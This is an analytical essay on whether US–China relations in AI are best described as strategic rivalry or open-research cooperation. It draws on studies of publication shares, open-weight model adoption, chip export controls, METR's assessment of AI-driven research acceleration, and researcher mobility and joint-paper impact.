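# Competition or collaboration in global AI: open research, the United States and China, and where rivalry dominates

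## What counts as competition, collaboration and openness in AI

The United States and China produce most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people often describe the two countries as rivals in a race. Since 2022 the American government has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips needed to train the largest AI models. Over the same years, researchers in both countries have continued to cite each other's papers, use each other's software and write some papers together. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how scientists work with language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text and can then write, answer questions and produce code. They found that researchers at American and Chinese institutions engage with Chinese models at broadly similar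 rates. Their own team spans universities in Illinois and California and a business school in Beijing.

### Competition, rivalry and cooperation

Commentators use the word "competition" for different things. Mazarr, Blake and colleagues searched the literature on international relations for an agreed definition and found none, as they report in *Understanding the Emerging Era of International Competition*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They defined competition as the attempt to gain advantage, often relative to others who seem to pose a challenge, by pursuing contested goods such as power, wealth and status. Such goods must be scarce, or it must matter who has more of them. By this definition, OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba in China compete when each wants software developers to build on its models. Friends can compete too, and Mazarr and colleagues give the example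 of the United States and the European Union seeking advantage in key industries. A race is a contest in which the parties value being ahead of one another, and it need not have a finish line.

Strategic rivalry is a harsher relationship, and only states can have it. Thompson, Sakuwa and Hosur Suhas, in *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics*, describe contests between states that see each other as threatening competitors and treat each other as enemies. Echevarria (2026), in *Strategic Rivalries*, takes three conditions for strategic rivalry from Thompson's earlier work. The two states see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, they are strong enough to challenge each other, and they are a source of recurring threats or disputes that could turn military. He judges that the United States and China meet all three.

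Echevarria, a professor at the US Army War College, also requires that a rival put weakening the other side's capacity to compete ahead of its other interests, with little regard for bargaining. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, makes nearly the same distinction. A government may regard another as a threat and still be willing to bargain with it over AI, which satisfies Thompson's conditions but not Echevarria's. Thompson's looser definition is more useful here, so strategic rivalry will mean competition between states in which each treats the other's gain as a threat to its own security or power. The American chip restrictions are the clearest AI example, since their purpose was to slow China's progress.

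Collaboration is joint work on a shared product. The paper by Jin and colleagues is a case of it.

Knowledge diffusion is one side's use of what the other has made public, which requires no contact between them. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for those that used a language model in the research itself. Among papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of models and had no observed link to China, an estimated 9.2% used a Chinese model that anyone can download. The figure was 37.1% among papers with authors at Chinese institutions. The preference for Chinese models is therefore much stronger in China, but researchers elsewhere also use them, and doing so required no cooperation.

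Policy cooperation is an agreement between governments to act, refrain from acting or inform one another. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which rules out leaving it to an AI system.

Strategic rivalry is a kind of competition, but otherwise two countries can have any one of these relationships without the others. American and European companies compete for AI customers while their governments remain allies. A programmer in Ohio can download a model from Hangzhou without a co-author in China or a treaty between the two countries. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on policy by signing arms control treaties, but they kept their weapons laboratories closed to each other and had hardly any scientific exchange. Evidence for one relationship is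 therefore weak evidence for another. For example, a large number of downloads demonstrates diffusion, but not trust, and still less a willingness to sign an agreement.

### Who is competing or collaborating

"China" and "the United States" are shorthand for several kinds of actor with different interests. Individual researchers want good tools and readers for their work. Companies want customers, and may seek them by giving a model away or by keeping it closed and charging for its use. Research bodies, such as universities, funding agencies and conference organisers, decide whom to admit, fund or publish, within the law. Governments are responsible for national security and can restrict all the others.

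The findings of Jin and colleagues vary with the actor and the type of document. In papers with company authors, American and Chinese firms both refer to models from both countries, with a modest preference for their own. American patents often mention American models but almost never mention Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers suspect that legal review and worries about government contracts explain much of this, and that the patents therefore understate how much American business uses Chinese models. That seems right, because a patent records what a company's lawyers were willing to disclose. The same company can therefore look more open in its papers than in its patents.

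The United States and China also differ in who produces their AI papers. According to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's yearly survey, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, industry produced about a quarter of American papers and 18% of Chinese ones. Government institutions produced about a quarter of China's. Rules that the Chinese government sets for its own institutes will therefore apply directly to a good deal of the country's research.

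### How AI research becomes public

AI researchers usually post a new result as a preprint, a paper put on an open website before expert review or without it. They often submit it to a conference next. Large annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML select papers by expert review, and in AI they carry at least as much weight as most journals. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted about 124,000 AI papers in journals, 62,000 at conferences and 62,500 in preprint repositories. The last figure understates the role of preprints, because a paper that starts as a preprint may later be counted as a journal or conference paper instead.

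Companies also issue technical reports with their new models. These look like papers, but no outside referee has to approve them, and the company decides how much to disclose. Code is shared separately, mostly through the website GitHub.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to its owner's service. This kind of access was the most common in 2025, accounting for 47 of the 102 notable models whose access Stanford HAI classified. Developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 and released it as open source for only four.

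Openness in AI is a matter of degree. Dunivin warns against equating open weights with open science, because a developer may release a model's weights but withhold the training data, training code and data-filtering procedures. Fully open publication means releasing a result with enough detail for outsiders to check it and build on it. With only the weights, outsiders can build on the model and test how it behaves, but they cannot repeat the training.

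### What a paper can pass on

Building an AI model requires chips, data and training methods. Chips do the arithmetic, adjusting billions of parameters a little at a time until the model predicts its training examples well. Those examples come from the data. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days. Training methods determine how much a developer gets out of its chips and data, and include the design of the model, the selection of the data and the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. A paper can explain a method almost completely, though it cannot pass on the practised skill of the engineers who made it work. It may also describe a dataset without providing it. Because readers must have their own chips, those with few can repeat a large experiment only on a smaller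 scale.

Published weights get around part of this problem. Anyone who downloads them gets the result of computing that someone else paid for, and needs only enough chips to run or adapt the model. Better methods and data can also partly make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. It achieves comparable results on several tests because its developers carefully pruned and curated their data.

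### A short history

In the 2010s, company laboratories published their research much as universities did. In 2017, researchers at Google published a paper describing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and developers everywhere built on it. As late as 2020, about half of notable models had open training code, by Stanford HAI's count. By 2023, developers were withholding the training code for most notable models.

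China's research output had been growing since well before that. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts China's share of the world's AI papers at 4.9% in 2000 and 28.7% in 2010. The share then fell to 17.0% by 2015, close to the American 15.6%, and most of China's present lead dates from after 2020. By 2025 China stood at 35.9% and the United States at 12.0%, down from 27.6% in 2000, although the 2025 figures are provisional. Because the world total grew, the smaller American share does not mean fewer American papers. Hung also points to the movement of American researchers into companies, whose work is less likely to appear in the database.

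In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls (legal limits on selling goods or technical knowledge abroad), restricted China's access to the chips used for the most advanced AI. It added more limits in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that by February had briefly matched the best American model, according to Stanford HAI. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier American rules. R1 therefore showed that a developer under restrictions could come close to the best models and publish the weights, but not that it could do so without American hardware.

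Chinese open models were adopted quickly. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that cumulative downloads of these models had passed those of American open models by August 2025, and that the gap had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. Jin and colleagues link China's turn towards open models to pressure from the chip controls. The timing fits, but the controls can hardly be the whole explanation, because their review of Chinese policy found official encouragement of open innovation as early as 2015. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, President Xi called for open-source development and sharing. As of early December 2026, the chip controls remain in place, the strongest publicly available models are American and closed, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

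### Each country's share of papers and models

The 2026 AI Index gives the following figures.

| Measure | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable models | 2025 | 59 | 35 |

The models come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects them for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates, so the list does not include every model. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a joint American and Chinese model would count for both.

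Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) has published two different model counts. The original chapter PDF gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, using Epoch AI's list as of 12 February 2026. The chapter's web page gives 59 and 35, as does the revised full report, which uses the list of 22 April. The later figures are preferable because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including older ones. The full report still says 2025 had fewer notable models than 2024, which was true of the February data (95 against 98) but is not true of the April data (102 against 98).

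Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the 2024 papers but kept them in the total, which lowers every country's share of papers. If the missing papers resemble the rest, leaving them out would raise the United States to 12% and China to about 29%, much nearer to Hung's 33.1% for China in the same year. The remaining difference probably comes from method. Hung uses a narrower definition of an AI paper and divides the credit for a joint paper among its authors, whereas Stanford HAI credits each country once.

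China leads in the number of papers on either method. The lead in influential papers is less clear. Hung attributes roughly 48% of high-impact papers in 2025 to China, but among the 100 most cited papers of 2024, more had American authors (46) than Chinese authors (41). The American lead has shrunk fast since 2021, when the counts were 64 and 33.

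## The case that AI is a strategic contest between states

China's growing output of papers and models worries American officials mainly because they regard AI as a source of national power. If AI were only a product, a better Chinese model would hurt a few American companies and help everyone who used it. People who see a strategic contest think such a model would also make the United States less secure. By the same reasoning, China becomes less secure when American companies pull ahead.

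### How officials and executives have argued it

The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In its opening lines, the administration placed the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Asia Times). It argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. President Trump wrote in the preamble that new technologies could reshape the global balance of power (quoted in Carvao, 2025). The aim is to "achieve and maintain" dominance, so the race has no set end. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025).

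Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, had made a more detailed argument six months earlier, just after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips. If China could get those chips, both countries would have such systems. He thought China might then take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have the systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help to make better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and admitted that the American lead might not last, but still concluded that export controls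 mattered most to the outcome.

Chinese officials have also described AI as a contest, but with more emphasis on self-reliance. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China a world leader in it by 2030. In April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should rely on itself in AI and concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. This aim is partly defensive, because a country that buys its chips from a rival can lose them whenever the rival decides, as China found in October 2022. A government can want self-reliance for that reason without believing that AI will soon outdo people at everything.

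China's economic planners have been more restrained than Amodei about where AI is heading. Their broadest plan for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical article from 2026, contrasts the plan with the American debate. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

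### The argument in premises

Put together, these documents support an argument of roughly this form:

1. AI adds to a state's economic and military power.
2. A lead can compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI.
3. Neither state can reliably check what the other promises about its AI work.
4. So each state must try to stay ahead, or at least not fall behind.

Few people deny that AI adds to a state's power, but the case for rivalry depends on whether that power is economic or military. The Diplomat's *The AI Superpower Rivalry* includes the objection that AI is not a zero-sum game, because different systems suit different tasks and American and Chinese companies can profit from working together. The objection is fair for commerce, where one country's growth often enriches its trading partners. It is much weaker for military uses, where relative gains matter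 because a better weapon for one side endangers the other.

If a lead in AI compounds, even a small one is worth a large effort, because a country that falls behind may never catch up. Without compounding, a country four months behind will have what its rival has now in four months, and can usually wait without much harm.

Some people who talk of a race don't rely on this premise. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Winning in this sense depends on customers adopting American products and finding it costly to switch. The two ideas of winning lead to opposite policies on chips. Amodei wanted to keep them from China, while Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

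An episode inside the United States illustrates the difficulty of verifying claims about AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, was allowed to read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR used the private version's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company's own public report can leave readers with the wrong impression, a rival government has good reason to distrust a promise about research it cannot inspect. The case for distrust is weaker for computing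 power, because large data centres are easier to find and count.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Two governments that both feared compounding might prefer to slow it down together, even under an agreement they could only partly verify. Amodei himself has moved in this direction. Brinsa notes that in September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, because their models were doing more and more of the work of creating their own successors.

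### Whether a lead compounds

In January 2025 the compounding premise was mostly a forecast. Some evidence now supports it, most directly METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

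The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used to train a model) was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

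Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions suggest that Anthropic considers what it has learned worth hiding from competitors.

Doubling the rate of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research work, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her account, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, efficiency must improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

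Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so producing two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

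Her figures depend on a very simple model, but if they are roughly right, AI is already doing an enormous amount of research work, and a tenfold increase in that work only doubled progress. Whether AI progress can sustain itself is therefore a separate question from whether AI helps research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, broke this feedback loop into steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He found METR's results strong evidence for the first step but less convincing on the second, since a shortage of computing for experiments could still hold research back later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too.

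Another, more ordinary explanation for what METR measured is that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In a discussion thread on the report, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's had theirs only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, which also fits nostalgebraist's account, though METR suggests other reasons for the difference.

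The change is even sharper in OpenAI's data. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

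This does not mean that the capabilities of OpenAI's models are growing seven times as fast. Loss does not measure the effect of the later training that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, as Kaplan pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was much more capable. The capability indices do not break from their trend when the loss does. Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reported METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

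The drop may also have a cause other than AI. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. That would cause a sudden drop that might not continue. This explanation seems at least as plausible as an AI-driven acceleration, though several more models at the new pace would count against it.

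The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research in at least one American company, but it does not yet establish that faster research produces AI that speeds up research further. Even if it does, a national lead would compound only if Chinese developers missed out on the same gains.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Recent estimates of the gap are smaller. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), updated in September, put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. By this measure, the leading closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the leading open ones. Epoch AI's index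 gives an average gap of about four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind as of 3 December 2026, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

These figures measure the gap between open and closed models. They approximate the gap between China and the United States only because the best open models are Chinese, and they would not reflect a stronger Chinese model that its developer kept closed. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for all years, because every test suits the models of its own period. Three to five months is a reasonable summary of the gap for public models.

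If the American lead were compounding, this gap should be growing. If the leader started four months ahead and doubled its pace for a year while the follower kept to the old pace, the follower would end the year with the ability the leader had eight months earlier. It would need another 16 months at its own pace to reach the leader's level at that point. Even if the leader moved at only 1.4 times the old pace, METR's figure for all developers, a four-month gap would grow to just over six months. The published estimates don't show the gap widening, although their methods differ too much for a precise comparison. Among public models, then, Chinese developers seem to have kept up with any American acceleration. They may have learned from American work or used AI in their own research, but the size of the gap does not show which.

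A short gap between American and Chinese models means that an American company cannot expect to be the only one with its released abilities for long. A few months hardly matter for most economic purposes, since businesses take longer than that to adopt a new tool. They could matter a great deal if one model made a sudden difference to weapons or cyberattacks.

Unreleased models are harder to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included, so a comparison of public models could miss the advantage that Amodei had in mind. OpenAI's loss data also include an unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their trend. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release, a three-month gap between public models means a real gap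 of six months, minus the time Chinese companies hold back their own models.

A country with an equally good model may still be at a disadvantage if it has fewer chips to run it on. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China could steal the first extremely capable models almost immediately, which would end the American monopoly Amodei hoped for. One reply was that China would probably still lack the computing power to compete. If AI does research, the number of copies a country can run may matter as much as how good the model is.

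### Who benefits from talk of a race

Many of the people who describe AI as a race have a commercial interest in doing so. The Transformer article draws on a then-forthcoming paper that its author wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The paper traces how American technology companies have used fear of China to seek government contracts and resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to run a website telling voters that the bill would let China take the lead.

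OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the proposals it submitted for the Action Plan in March 2025, and used China to argue for every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

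The chip debate is perhaps the clearest example. Anthropic has argued that beating China requires strict controls on chip sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Companies can use the goal of winning to support opposite policies, each in line with their own business, so the argument should not carry much weight when a company makes it.

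A story can serve someone's interests and still be true, but the critique does show that one should look for evidence from people without the same stake. Some of that evidence supports the rivalry view. American lobbyists played no part in the Chinese government's decision to aim for leadership in AI. The American government restricted chip sales over the objections of Nvidia, which stood to lose a great deal of money. METR, which had no chips or models to sell, found that Anthropic was speeding up.

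Other evidence supports the critics. China's planning documents do not describe a race to AGI, and Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. This weakens American companies' claim that the Chinese state is already racing to build AGI, but does not rule it out. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans quickly.

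Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive lead a "dangerous fiction", partly because belief in it could make it real. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. Officials there could reasonably ask why they should accept limits when Washington had announced it meant to dominate. So the idea of a race can give both governments real reasons to compete, even if it began as a sales pitch. After four years of chip restrictions, China has such reasons whatever American companies first intended.

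## The case that open research makes cooperation the default

Scientists and programmers in the United States and China have built on each other's results for decades. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls the two countries' AI ecosystems "inextricably enmeshed". Some observers conclude that a race would damage an arrangement that benefits both countries. Their argument starts from how research works, while people who describe AI as a strategic contest start from what governments want and fear.

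In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects to seeing AI as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Xiao argues that AI depends on suppliers, researchers and open-source programmers (who publish their code for others to use and change) in both the United States and China. In Xiao's view, talk of a race hides this dependence, encourages speed over safety, and leads each government to see even the other's precautions as hostile.

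### The premises

Few writers set out the whole argument, but several of them hold parts of it:

1. Most useful methods become public. Xiao holds that even the most advanced systems come from "cumulative, transnational innovation", which could hardly accumulate if each country kept its methods secret.
2. Neither country can keep an idea to itself for long. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can fence off hardware, but that a "porous software layer" makes a clean break impossible.
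3. Both countries gain from what the other publishes. *From Race to Co-opetition*, a newsletter essay, points to Chinese companies that have used Western open-source software such as Linux and Android for more than twenty years. American companies now build on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen.
4. Shared methods, training and careers create lasting ties. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, concluded that scientists who move between the two countries bring about fruitful joint work.
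5. So cooperation is the normal condition and rivalry the interruption. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) comes closest to this. It found the two research communities closely linked and apparently unaffected by relations between their governments.

Some of these writers would not conclude that cooperation is the default. Xiao expects competition to continue and sees a "profound deficit of trust" between the two governments. The essay therefore recommends small steps, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The governments would not need to start so small if cooperation between them were already normal.

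### Why ideas are hard to keep

Any number of people can use an idea at once. When Nvidia sells a chip to a company in Texas, nobody in Shenzhen can use that chip, but a paper on a public website reaches both places on the same day. This is why export controls work better on hardware than on methods.

Much AI research becomes public. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among the authors, followed by Google and two more universities in Beijing. Researchers in either country would miss much of the field if they read only papers from their own.

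These numbers cannot show that most useful methods become public, because a count of papers leaves out methods that companies keep secret. Leading laboratories may publish a great deal while withholding their most important methods.

Secrecy seems to protect an advantage only briefly, though. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes Chinese open-weight models that soon come close to each leading American one. Most of the American models are closed, so Chinese developers must be catching up without a full published description of the methods. They may work out the methods themselves, hire people who know them or train on the American models' outputs. Either country might therefore keep an advantage in methods for a few months, but is unlikely to keep it for years.

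*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese authors wrote more than 70% of the country's AI papers without foreign partners, and concluded that learning from abroad played a secondary role in China's growth. But co-authorship is a poor measure of learning, because a team in Beijing that read Google's Transformer paper and built on it would count as working independently. The figures are good evidence that China did not need American co-authors to grow, but only weak evidence that it could have grown without American papers.

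Both countries also clearly gain from open software, but the gain does not require goodwill. *From Race to Co-opetition* lists lower dependence among the reasons companies in both countries adopt each other's open code. Rivals have as much reason as partners to want this independence, because a company that can run a model on its own machines no longer needs the foreign supplier's permission.

### Ding on adoption

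Ding gives a further reason not to guard ideas too closely. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), a podcast from a Washington research centre, he argued that the outcome of a technological competition depends more on how widely a technology spreads among its users than on which country makes the next breakthrough, which many people assume is decisive. He calls this diffusion too, but he means spread through a country's economy, not from one country to the other. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the subject of Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), draws the argument from past technological revolutions.

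The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025) disputes the fear that the leader in AI will dominate the world economy. It argues that growth will depend on how well businesses use AI, and that because the digital economy is global, this growth will not stay in the leading country. It also questions the White House's expectation, in its Action Plan, that the leader will set the world's technical standards.

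This is a good reply to fears about economic growth, but a weaker one to the fear that a lead in AI compounds, because a laboratory can put a new model to work on its own research within days.

Ding's theory is also a theory of competition. A government could accept all of it, stop worrying about published papers, and compete hard to get AI into its factories first. China's AI+ Initiative seems to take roughly this approach. Ding also co-authored Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), which examines how countries could harmonise their frameworks for governing AI. If he is right about adoption, governments give up less by cooperating in this way, but they may still choose not to.

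### Researchers who move between the countries

Researchers also take methods with them when they move. In 1998 Microsoft set up a laboratory in Beijing, Microsoft Research Asia. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) counts among China's leading open-source AI companies. Many researchers have moved from China to the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent".

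AlShebli and colleagues measured how far such moves lead to later joint work. They identified some 363,000 AI scientists from about 5.4 million AI papers, dated 2000 to 2021, in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. China and the United States were each the largest source of AI scientists moving to the other.

They then compared scientists who had moved with others in the same country who had not, matching them on career length, number of papers and citations. For scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54% of later papers had a co-author in the United States, compared with 3% for the comparison group. For scientists who had moved from China to the United States, 42% of later papers had a co-author in China, compared with 1.5%.

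Scientists who move can be expected to keep working with old colleagues, so how long those ties last is more informative. Among scientists who moved to China, the share of joint work fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% ten years later, while among those who moved to the United States it rose from 45% to 51%.

Moving explains only part of the difference in ties between these scientists and the comparison group. About 98.8% of those who moved to the United States and 96% of those who moved to China had Asian ancestry, judging by their names. Many probably had a shared language, former classmates or family in the other country, which most of the comparison group lacked. The ties therefore depend on a fairly narrow group, and a change in visa rules could affect nearly all of them at once.

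The United States and China can also compete more easily over skilled people than over papers, because researchers in both countries can read the same paper, but each usually has a full-time job in only one country. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment treats the contest over models as largely a contest for talent.

Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, accepts that the two countries are competing but still defends openness. The United States has had a lasting advantage in its ability to attract and keep foreign scientists, so turning them away may hurt it more than China. Simon and Wagner (2025) add that, across science as a whole, Americans would lose access to Chinese work and know less about it if ties were cut. Both arguments treat openness as a better way to compete, so an official who regards China as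 a threat could accept them.

### Whether joint papers have more impact

If both countries gain from working together, their joint papers should be better than those each writes without the other. AlShebli and colleagues tested this by measuring a paper's impact as the number of citations it received in its first two years. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and counted it as joint if at least one co-author worked in the other country.

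A simple comparison would be misleading because joint papers had larger teams, and those led from China more often came from a top institution. Either difference could raise citations without any help from abroad. The researchers therefore used coarsened exact matching, which groups papers that are alike on chosen traits and compares them only within each group. They compared joint papers with papers that had the same publication year, team size and last author's institution, but no partner in the other country.

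Throughout the period, papers led from China received more citations when they had an American partner. Papers led from the United States got no benefit from a Chinese partner in the first decade, but a significant one in the last five years of the data. AlShebli and colleagues chart the percentage difference year by year without giving an overall figure. They write in their summary that the two countries "have always been more impactful when collaborating", but by their results this is true only of papers led from China.

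The higher impact may partly reflect who chooses to collaborate. Well-connected scientists find foreign partners more easily and would attract more citations anyway. AlShebli and colleagues compared papers that had the same last author, and the advantage remained, so differences between laboratory heads cannot explain all of it. The same head might still save the best ideas or the strongest students for joint projects, which the comparison could not detect.

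A joint paper may also have more readers. Scientists tend to cite work from their own country, so the researchers repeated the analysis without citations from the last author's country and found the same pattern. But this check still counted citations from the partner's country, so an American paper with a Chinese co-author could still gain because more people in China had heard of it.

Joint papers appeared at a higher rate at five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers do not see the authors' names. But these rates were not matched for team size and institution. Together, the checks make it likely that collaboration improves the work, though nobody has established by how much.

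The advantage was larger in AI than in the seven other areas of computer science the researchers examined. Both countries also had an advantage when working with several other partners. Of the partners compared, China was the most valuable to the United States, but the United States was less valuable to China than India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada were. AlShebli and colleagues tentatively suggest that the United States may therefore have more to lose from discouraging joint work.

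These data are limited evidence for the wider argument because they end in 2021, before the chip controls and before language models took over much of the field. Joint papers were also a small fraction of either country's output, so Caixin Global's *China, US Remain Bound in AI Race Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (2025) goes too far in describing innovation as dominated by joint research and cross-border teams. A government worried about relative gains will also want to know which country benefits more, and citation counts don't measure that.

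### Whether rivalry is the interruption

*A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* traced the number and topics of AI papers in both countries. Around 1990, researchers in both turned sharply towards neural networks, the family of methods behind today's language models, and China's topics later became more like America's. The paper found no clear point at which the two communities began to compete.

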